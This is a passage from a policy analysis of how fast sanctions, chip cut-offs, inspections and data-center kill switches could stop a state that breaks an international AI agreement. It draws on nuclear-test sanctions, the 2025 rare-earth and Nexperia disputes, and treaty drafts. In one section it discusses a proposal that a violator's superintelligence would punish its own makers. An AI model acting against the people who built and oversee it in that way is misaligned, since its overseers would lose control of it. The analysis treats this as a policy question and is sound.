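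Economic size doesn't solve this problem. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even very advanced states. In an exchange published with the Forethought discussion, he pointed out that the US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. The reply was that an economic lead on the scale Forethought describes would eventually bring technology that could defeat a nuclear arsenal. That may be right, but the technology could arrive long after the threshold, and sanctions would continue in the meantime.

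Deterrence may still protect sanctions less well than it protects territory. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which the side that cares more will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. A violator might care more about ending an embargo than a distant sender cares about keeping it. But the violator would have to make the first threat, while the senders would only be withholding trade. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006 and badly wants sanctions relief, but it has not been able to frighten other states into granting it.

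Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so with almost no loss. A violator with only a decisive advantage might win any confrontation and still lose more by forcing dozens of countries to trade with it than it would from the sanctions.

The time needed depends on the weapon. A new cyberattack might be ready within weeks of the threshold. A physical weapon needs factories and then, as Fearon stresses, thousands of decisions about how the armed forces will use it. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites this to warn that defenders may adapt too slowly to threats that AI discovers. An attacker that needed large new weapons would face similar delays,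 unless its AI had also sped up manufacturing.

### How a small lead could widen, and how long it might last

These doubts are weaker if AI research becomes very fast. The violator's power over the senders depends on how far its AI is ahead of theirs, and a lead of a few months could be a much larger gap in capability when research is fast.

If the senders are six months behind and AI capability doubles every year, the violator's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the senders'. If capability doubles every month, the same delay makes them 64 times as capable. A participant in the Forethought discussion applies this reasoning to weapons, arguing that if research ran at 100 times its normal speed, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary military progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise suggests that a state that automated military research could jump years, decades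 or even centuries ahead.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, agrees that AI that improves AI could widen a lead of a few months and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But he finds that the most extreme growth is harder to achieve than many economic models suggest. Growth depends crucially on the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, better methods of initial training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Capability can grow toward infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely.

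He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off. If so, the violator's lead would eventually shrink again, because a follower six months behind on the same path would reach the same plateau six months later. The violator could then have an enormous advantage for a short time. To make that advantage last, it would have to hold its rivals back or build up industry and weapons before they caught up.

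But the senders might not be on the same path. If they had stopped their own research under the agreement, they would have to restart it. Delaney notes that a state can follow quickly if it can steal the leader's models, but may lack the chips to compete even with identical ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that rivals may expect to catch up or to find an advantage outside AI, which would give them reason to hold out.

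Governments could believe that success would make them immune to sanctions without good evidence for it. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. A violator that expected its own project to disempower its rivals in the same way would discount any sanctions due to continue after it succeeded, even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

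### What happened to sanctions after nuclear tests

The senders may also give up the penalties without being forced to. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons despite threatened penalties, and the penalties turned out very differently.

| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that led to the sanctions | May 11 and 13, 1998 | May 28 and 30, 1998 | October 9, 2006 |
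| Main sanctions | US sanctions, within days | US sanctions, within days | UN sanctions, after five days |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Never joined | Never joined | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| Later tests | None | None | Five, from 2009 to 2017 |
| Who could lift the sanctions | Congress, then the US president | Congress, then the US president | The Security Council, subject to a veto |
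| Fate of the sanctions | Largely lifted by late 2001 | Largely lifted by late 2001 | Tightened until 2017, then kept in force |

US law required the president to sanction India and Pakistan and gave him no general power to waive the penalties, but they began to weaken almost at once. In July 1998, Congress exempted credit for farm exports because American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan. In October, Congress gave the president temporary power to waive other measures, and it later made that power permanent. President Clinton eased several sanctions before the end of the year and stopped opposing international loans to Pakistan, which was close to default.

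President Bush waived the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests on September 22, 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had already begun to see India as a valuable partner in Asia. Japan dropped its measures in October. Neither India nor Pakistan had given up its weapons or joined the treaty.

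Sanctions on North Korea grew harsher as its weapons improved. By the end of 2017, the Security Council had banned the country's exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and limited its oil imports. In 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for relief from the most damaging sanctions, but Trump refused. Later that year, China and Russia proposed easing the sanctions, but lifting them required American consent.

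All three states succeeded, so success alone can't explain the difference. The most important factor seems to have been what the senders wanted from the target. Pakistan had a military coup in 1999 and was out of favor in Washington, but it got relief as soon as the United States needed its help. North Korea had little to offer except disarmament, and it kept testing, whereas India and Pakistan announced that they would stop. The rules also mattered, because a president could end the American sanctions alone, while any permanent member of the Security Council could veto an end to the UN ones.

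The UN rules kept the sanctions in place, but North Korea got some relief in practice by becoming useful to Russia, a powerful state. After 2022, Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine, bought it from North Korea, and in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

A state that broke an AI agreement it had signed would be in the same legal position as North Korea, but if it succeeded it would have far more to sell than India did. Forethought expects advanced AI to be most valuable when combined with foreign factories, workers and raw materials. Even after the violator succeeded, then, both it and each state sanctioning it would lose a great deal from not trading with each other. The bigger the breakthrough, the more tempted members would be to leave the sanctions coalition.

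The senders might also have no clear point at which to give up. Everyone can detect a nuclear test, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds no obvious threshold for acting when it discusses when a state might attack a rival's AI project. Relief would probably come one exemption at a time. It began that way for India and Pakistan, with an exemption for wheat, and the equivalent for an AI violator might be medicines or essential software.

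Even a fairly quick settlement leaves some deterrence. The sanctions on India and Pakistan lasted about 40 months. Suppose a violator is certain to succeed in two years and faces the loss schedule and 5 percent discount rate used earlier. If sanctions continued for another 40 months after it crossed the threshold, the break-even prize would rise from 3.1 percent of a year's GDP to about 16 percent. That could matter to a government that wants a modest commercial lead, but not to one that expects to dominate the world.

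### Promising a punishment that lasts

Senders could try to remove a violator's hope of a settlement by promising in advance to keep punishing it even if it succeeds. Manheim's October 2026 proposal calls for a punishment more than proportionate to any advantage gained from defecting. The superintelligence that the violator had built would impose the punishment, so the proposal needs no new court or sanctions committee.

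Such a punishment would deter the violator only if the violator thought it reasonably likely. Let *r* be the chance that the AI punishes its makers, and let their net loss if it does be *k* times the prize. If nothing else can go wrong, defection has a negative expected value when *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 percent if the net loss equals the prize and 10 percent if it is nine times the prize.

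Manheim accepts that an AI might not care about broken agreements, but argues that such an AI would be untrustworthy and therefore even more foolish to build. A violator confident that its AI would obey orders could easily disagree. Manheim also expects the agreement to be so widely discussed that a developer could hardly keep it out of the training data. But an AI can know about a norm without acting on it, and the violator would control the rest of its training. He claims only that the proposal would shift incentives at least marginally, which seems right.

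If states enforce the sanctions, they have to want to continue after the project has succeeded. By then sanctions can no longer prevent it, and each year of lost trade hurts the senders too. They may still hope to make the violator accept limits on how it uses its AI, or to deter other states from following its example. Deterring others is worth the lost trade if more violators are likely, but if the first violator gains permanent dominance, there may be no other potential violators to deter. A promise of lasting punishment is therefore more believable when the AI advantage would be limited or temporary than when the violator would gain permanent dominance, which is the case senders fear most.

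Senders can make a settlement harder by writing into the agreement that sanctions can be lifted only by a vote that any major member can veto. UN sanctions on North Korea stayed in place this way even though two permanent members wanted to ease them. This rule would not stop a member from ignoring the sanctions. It could also weaken the incentive to comply, because a violator that gave up its project could not be sure of relief.

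With an escrow, the punishment would not depend on the senders' patience, because the violator would have handed over the penalty in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests escrow as a way for the United States to promise not to use a decisive advantage to destroy its rivals, and an AI agreement could use it similarly. Each member would place money, chips or other assets with a third party and lose them if it broke the rules, so the senders would not have to give up any trade to punish a violator.

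According to the paper, the idea has serious problems. A state that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to cheat. A deposit that governments would accept today may be too small to matter after rapid growth, though they could increase it over time. A violator with superior weapons might also take its assets back by force. The holder could threaten to destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the violator would have to strike the escrow and its rivals at the same time. A state could leave a deposit in place indefinitely if the deposit were chips housed abroad that their owner could use remotely. But the paper rates it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today.

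## Choosing measures that act sooner

Sanctions by a broad coalition would probably take one to two years to seriously hurt a violator, plus the time needed to impose them. The coalition can shorten this delay by agreeing on penalties before anyone cheats, or by withholding something the violator will soon run out of. It can also slow the AI project itself, or take steps in advance to make any breakout take longer.

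| Measure | Time until it has an effect | Cost to the senders | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties agreed in advance | Days or weeks to the first sanction, but the pain builds no faster | Lost trade, and penalties on innocent states after false alarms | Members don't carry them out |
| Cutting off one essential input | Three to eight weeks to the first factory stoppages | Lost sales, and customers who never return | The target has stockpiles or substitutes, or would rather suffer than concede |
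| Denying new chips | Many months or years | Lost chip sales, and retaliation | Installed chips keep running |
| Keeping methods and models secret | Months | Less open research | The violator already leads, or already has the knowledge |
| Compute limits, and data centers that a rival can disable | Possibly hours, if the arrangements are already in place | Slower growth, and dependence on foreign sites | The violator hides chips or takes control of the sites |

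The first two measures still work only if the violator's government decides to concede, and most governments facing ambitious demands never do. The others delay the violator in reaching the threshold even if its leaders never consider conceding.

### Deciding on the penalties in advance

Penalties agreed in advance can prevent political delays like the six years European governments took to use snapback sanctions on Iran. In Gan's example, the response to cheating is to restart a rival AI program, and each of the first two months of delay shortens the time the agreement can last by about four months.

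The middle-power proposal sets red lines for AI research and attaches a countermeasure to each. As a state's work becomes more dangerous, the penalties rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. A government outside the agreement can therefore see in advance which penalties each breach would bring. All members take each step together, so any retaliation is spread across the coalition.

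The agreement takes effect only when its members account for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments can sign without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to matter. According to the proposal, membership will become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders will lose more trade. Eventually each superpower might join to avoid being the last one left out.

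The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions, but they would have little general economic leverage. In 2024 they bought a little under a fifth of China's goods exports, worth about 3.5 percent of Chinese GDP, and about a fifth of American goods exports, worth about 1.5 percent of American GDP. Even if neither superpower found new customers, the lost sales would be below the 5 percent of output used earlier as the threshold for serious pain. These figures leave out services and the damage from losing imported parts, which could be much larger. A coalition of the minimum size would therefore have to rely on the few goods that a superpower cannot easily buy elsewhere.

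The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has less to say about penalties and more about establishing the facts quickly.

| Step in the draft | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
| It explains its conduct | 5 days |
| It opens a suspected site after the Executive Council orders an inspection | 24 hours |
| The Executive Council rules on whether there was a violation | None |

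Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They think even five days may be too long for AI. Until inspectors reach a suspected site, officials from another member may watch it and search anyone who leaves.

If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions, though no one is obliged to impose them. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says that it acts by unanimous consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification and by letting any state impose sanctions without the Council's approval. But states would then be making separate political decisions again, which is what caused the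 delay over Iran.

A drafter could combine the two designs by using the inspection deadlines to establish a violation and the red lines to set the penalty. The main danger is a false alarm. Suppose monitors check 200 data centers every month and wrongly report a violation once in every thousand checks, which produces an average of 2.4 false alarms a year. If a real violation happens once in twenty years and the monitors have a 90 percent chance of catching it, about 98 percent of all alarms will be false. An embargo triggered automatically by the first alarm would nearly always punish an innocent state.

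A second check solves most of this problem. Suppose inspectors visit every site that raises an alarm, wrongly confirm 1 percent of the false alarms and correctly confirm 90 percent of the real violations. The coalition would then punish an innocent state about once in 42 years, and 63 percent of its penalties would be deserved. The visit might take a week or two, a short delay if the breakout time is a year. In the meantime, the coalition can take a step that is easy to undo. For example, MIRI's draft lets the agreement's technical body pause an approved training run that alarms it. The agreement could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, since a refusal is much easier to prove than what happened inside the building.

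Members may still fail to carry out penalties they have agreed to. Making penalties automatic helps more with starting them than with sustaining them, as the United States showed when it quickly granted exemptions from its mandatory sanctions on India and Pakistan. Even if members act together, a superpower can still aim its retaliation at one of them. Retaliation that cost a country with a $1 trillion economy $50 billion a year would take 5 percent of its output. Shared across a coalition producing 20 percent of world GDP, the same loss would be about 0.2 percent of the coalition's output. Members therefore need a common fund to compensate any member the violator singles out, as well as penalties for leaving the coalition.

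A published schedule of penalties would also help avoid a misunderstanding like the one before Suez, when British ministers did not expect the American response. But it would not make the penalties hurt an economy any sooner. To do that, the senders need to be able to withhold something the target cannot do without.

### Striking an exposed point

Two disputes in 2025 show how fast a shortage can reach foreign factories. In both, China was the sender.

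The first concerned rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring a license for each export of seven of these metals.

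Factories began to stop in May, four to eight weeks after China restricted rare earth exports. Ford paused production of its Explorer because a plant had run out of magnets. A Volvo plant in South Carolina stopped a week later, probably for the same reason (Kelley Blue Book's *Rare Earth Mineral Fight Disrupting Car Production*). By week nine, several production lines and plants in Europe had shut and Suzuki had stopped making some models (Fortune, 2025). Chinese officials had granted only a quarter of the hundreds of license requests from car-parts suppliers (Mining Weekly's *China's rare earth export curbs hit the auto industry worldwide*).

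On June 6, Trump said that Xi had agreed to let the metals flow to the United States. China's commerce ministry promised on June 8 to resume granting permits, and Trump announced a tentative deal on June 11, in week ten. Argus Media's *Ford stops factories on tight rare earths supply* (2025) gives both dates. Supplies recovered slowly, and on June 13 Ford's chief executive still described them as "day to day" in Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is ‘Day to Day’* (2025).

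By early July, Washington had lifted restrictions on sales to China of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts. It had imposed these only in May and June, so it was mostly reversing its own moves in the same dispute. In mid-July it also let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the magnet deal. A shortage of car parts had helped China obtain more compute, so a coalition that plans to withhold chips should first check what the violator could withhold in return.

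The second dispute involved Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia sends most of the chips it makes in Europe to China for packaging. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to restrict the company's management because of serious concerns about its chief executive's actions. The order let ministers block company decisions but did not give the government ownership, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*.

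| Days after China's export ban | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (October 4) | China stops exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
| 23 | Honda halves output at its plant in Ontario |
| 24 | Honda stops production in Mexico |
| About 34 | Honda hears that shipments have resumed |
| 46 (November 19) | The Dutch government suspends its order |

Caixin Global (2025) gives the dates for the ban and the cut in Ontario. Honda expected to make 110,000 fewer vehicles and put the cost at about ¥150 billion ($969 million), according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*. Honda is a Japanese company, and the plants that stopped first were in Canada and Mexico, so much of the damage fell on countries outside the dispute. A coalition that cut off a widely used part could harm its own members in the same way.

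The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented the suspension as a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill. It was only a partial concession because, as Nexperia (2025) pointed out the same day, a separate court ruling still kept the chief executive out of his post. At the end of December, China was still demanding that the Netherlands correct its "mistake", according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

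In both disputes, the first stoppages came within two months and the other government made a concession within about three. But the demands were small. Washington gave up some recent trade restrictions, and The Hague suspended one order about one company. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, applies the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic pressure to work: the sender needs the trade less than the target does, the target cannot buy the goods elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand is proportionate to the issue. Pressure through rare earths largely met these conditions. A demand that a superpower give up superintelligence would not meet the last one, however painful the shortage.

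Pressure on an exposed point may therefore be better for winning a smaller step, such as readmitting inspectors or pausing one training run. That step could still give slower measures the months they need to work.

### Whether the same shortage would work twice

Stockpiles can reduce the harm from a second cut-off. A factory that gets only a quarter of its usual supply and stops after seven weeks must have started with about five weeks of stock (7 × 0.75). With six months of stock, it could have run for eight months. Magnets are small, so they are easier to store than oil. But China licenses each shipment, so it can notice and refuse unusually large orders.

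New mines and refineries take much longer. In June 2025, the EU named 13 projects outside its borders that could increase its supply of important minerals. Few such projects can replace a dominant supplier within a year or two, so this exposure would probably last through a short AI dispute, though perhaps not through an agreement meant to hold for decades.

The evidence so far suggests that the threat remained effective for at least six months. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products made with Chinese ones. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which China paused the new controls for a year. In return, the United States cut a tariff by ten percentage points and suspended a rule that had extended its export bans to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China won these concessions before most of its new controls had taken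 effect, although Trump had also threatened it with much higher tariffs.

China has since extended the pause to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports, and the April 2025 licensing rule remains in force. It has also extended a separate pause on restrictions affecting gallium, germanium and other minerals to January 27 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). A sender can thus keep using a suspended threat until the target finds other suppliers.

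Nexperia's simple chips proved easier to replace. The Dutch side stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese plants, and the Chinese unit began producing its own. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Nexperia was suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion over an alleged rival supply chain in China. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026 after the wafer supplies stopped (Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026)), and its shares fell more than 70 percent that year. If the companies rebuild their supply chains separately, neither government will be able to use this shortage as leverage again.

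An AI project is also harder to disrupt than a car factory, which needs a constant supply of magnets and chips. A finished data center mainly needs electricity and occasional spare parts. A shortage elsewhere in the economy would put pressure on the government but wouldn't stop training runs. To slow the project directly, the senders have to withhold what it needs to expand.

### Why a chip cut-off takes so long

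Advanced AI chips come from an unusually narrow supply chain. According to MIRI, American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory. A coalition that included these companies' governments could stop new deliveries almost at once, but a violator could keep using the chips it already had.

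The United States tried a partial cut-off on October 7, 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that met the new limits, including the H800, and Chinese companies could buy these legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model behind R1. It released R1, the best-known Chinese AI model, in January 2025, 27 months after the controls began.

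The controls did hurt Chinese AI companies, but the effects took time to appear. In July 2024, 21 months after the controls began, DeepSeek's founder said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In January 2026, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models said a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said serving customers used most of his team's compute, which left little for research.

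After four years of controls, the best Chinese models were nevertheless only some months behind the American frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, led the world's open-weight models (those anyone can download) in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

This record cannot show how a complete cut-off would work, because Chinese companies smuggled chips and rented others abroad, and the US government repeatedly changed its policy. It let H20 sales resume in 2025 and adopted a more flexible policy for reviewing license applications in January 2026. The gap might also have been smaller without any controls. Still, the record shows that getting results within a year would require several governments to enforce a much stricter ban.

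Even a perfect ban would do little against a short project. In Gan's model, a violator's research capacity doubles every year as its compute grows. If its supply of new chips stops on the first day, a project that would have taken *T* months takes

(12/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) months.

| Project length with growing compute | Length with no new chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.2 months | 1.2 months |
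| 12 months | 17.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 18 months | 31.7 months | 13.7 months |
| 24 months | 51.9 months | 27.9 months |

These figures assume that the violator relies on its own research. A chip ban has the same weakness as slow sanctions, because it prevents growth that a short project would hardly have used. MIRI adds that chips break down and become outdated, so a violator's stock would shrink. But if a tenth of the chips failed each year, research capacity in Gan's model would fall by only about 5 percent a year.

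### Chips or knowledge

A follower also progresses by learning from the leader. In Gan's example, this diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. That share is a model output, not a measurement, but it would help explain why chip controls alone have not left Chinese developers further behind.

Gan compares several ways to slow a follower that is racing toward a paused leader. The last column gives the chance of a global catastrophe if the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause and do safety research.

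| Measure against the follower | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29 percent |
| Halve the growth of its research capacity | 13.3 months | 24 percent |
| Cut its own research speed by 25 percent | 13.5 months | 24 percent |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 18 percent |

The table compares a 50 percent cut in diffusion with a 25 percent cut in research speed, which may be why it seems to favor restricting knowledge. In the simplified example given earlier, halving either one lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 16.5. Gan also leaves out what each measure would cost and whether it is feasible. Since four times the compute only doubles research speed in the model, cutting speed by 25 percent would require taking away about 44 percent of the follower's research compute, and cutting it by 50 percent would require taking away 75 percent.

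To reduce diffusion, the leader would have to guard its models against theft, stop publishing important methods, and limit rivals' ability to train their systems on its models' answers. These measures reduce trade only a little, but they make research less open. They also conflict with Plan A's proposal that developers publish how they train their models so that outsiders can check for danger, and they do nothing against a violator that already leads.

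Each of these measures gains less than three months in Gan's main example. That could be enough time for an inspection and a quick response, but not for sanctions that need another year to take effect.

Another reason for caution is that a violator may need fewer chips than the senders think. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high.

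The speed of that progress determines how long a chip shortage can delay a violator. Suppose a cut-off leaves a violator with a tenth of the compute it needs for a training run. If better algorithms divide the requirement by three each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the violator can do the run after about 25 months. If they divide it by six each year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the wait is about 15 months.

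The calculation assumes that the violator can keep improving its algorithms, or copy other people's improvements, while it is short of chips. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lasting shortage should therefore slow algorithmic progress too, though by less if the violator can read about methods developed elsewhere.

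### Lengthening the breakout time beforehand

Senders can gain much more time before a violation than after it, mainly by limiting the total stock of compute. To do that, members first have to find the chips that already exist.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the plan would bring AI chips under inspection. Most AI chips are in data centers too large to hide, and chipmakers' customer records would help inspectors trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments would move these to licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect, and inspectors at the factories would make sure new chips went there too. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

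The plan's designers expect that a state using only the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This depends on controlling new chips. By Gan's equations, a hidden program with 1.5 percent of the leader's research compute would need about 21 years to go from automated engineering to superhuman science if its stock of chips could not grow, but only about four if its compute doubled every six months. Better algorithms would shorten both times, so the agreement also has to slow algorithm development or lower its compute limits as algorithms improve.

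Plan A allows the stock of licensed compute to grow but makes that growth reversible, because each country would build its new data centers so that the other could disable them. One method is a kill switch controlled by the rival. Another is to build in third countries, such as Mongolia for American data centers and Canada for Chinese ones, so that the rival could destroy them without bombing the owner's territory.

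Suppose compute has grown a hundredfold since the deal. Under Gan's equations, a violator could go from automated engineering to superhuman science in about three months. If its rival disabled all the new chips on the first day, the same work would take 18 months even if the violator immediately began to expand again, or almost 32 months if it could not. No economic sanction considered so far would delay a project so close to success by that much.

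Disabling the chips would also be a severe economic penalty. Plan A describes a scenario in which AI does most paid work by the mid-2030s, so a country that lost its new data centers would suffer serious harm within days. This dependence also makes the arrangement dangerous, because a rival could use the switches for blackmail and a false alarm could cause a depression. Governments would have to trust that hackers could not reach the switches. A violator might remove the devices or send troops to hold the foreign sites, though either move would reveal its plans. The arrangement covers only new data centers, so both sides would keep the compute they had before the deal.

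Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that leaves openly must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable under supervision its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. A state that wants superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, as North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests. The draft therefore also raises the idea of mutual kill switches for the United States and China.

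Members can also make the agreement worth keeping for longer by committing to the same safety research and verifying it. Gan finds that this can make cooperation in the main example last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The commitment makes compliance safer and therefore more valuable, so both governments are willing to pay for closer monitoring. It does not slow a breakout.

Some authors would turn to force if sanctions were still too slow. Scher and colleagues, for example, would allow sabotage, seizures and strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

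### A checklist for a treaty drafter

1. **Add up the delays.** Estimate the time to detect a violation, confirm it, decide on a response and make that response effective. The total should be well below the shortest plausible breakout time. Repeat the estimate at least twice a year, and after any large advance in algorithms.
2. **Fix the penalties before anyone cheats.** Write each one into the agreement and into members' domestic laws. Once inspectors confirm a violation, it should start unless members vote to stop it.
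3. **Separate alarms from proof.** Let a first alarm pause the suspected training run and bring inspectors within 24 hours. Save sanctions for a confirmed violation or a refusal to admit them.
4. **Set a deadline for the ruling,** and do not let the accused state vote on it.
5. **Protect the members that pay most.** Create a fund to compensate any country that the violator singles out for retaliation, and set a penalty for leaving the coalition early.
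6. **List the exposed points on both sides.** For each essential input, record how many months of stock the buyer holds, who else could supply it and how long a substitute would take. Update the list every year.
7. **Match the demand to the pressure.** Use a short, sharp shortage to win a pause or an inspection, and state exactly what the violator has to do to end it.
8. **Find the existing chips and control new ones** before relying on any limit on training. Cap the total stock of compute, or make its growth reversible.
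9. **Decide what to keep secret.** Guard advanced models and methods that would speed a breakout, but leave enough open for outsiders to check safety.
10. **Test the off switches.** Agree on what evidence justifies using them, who can give the order, and how an owner can challenge a false alarm before the damage is done.
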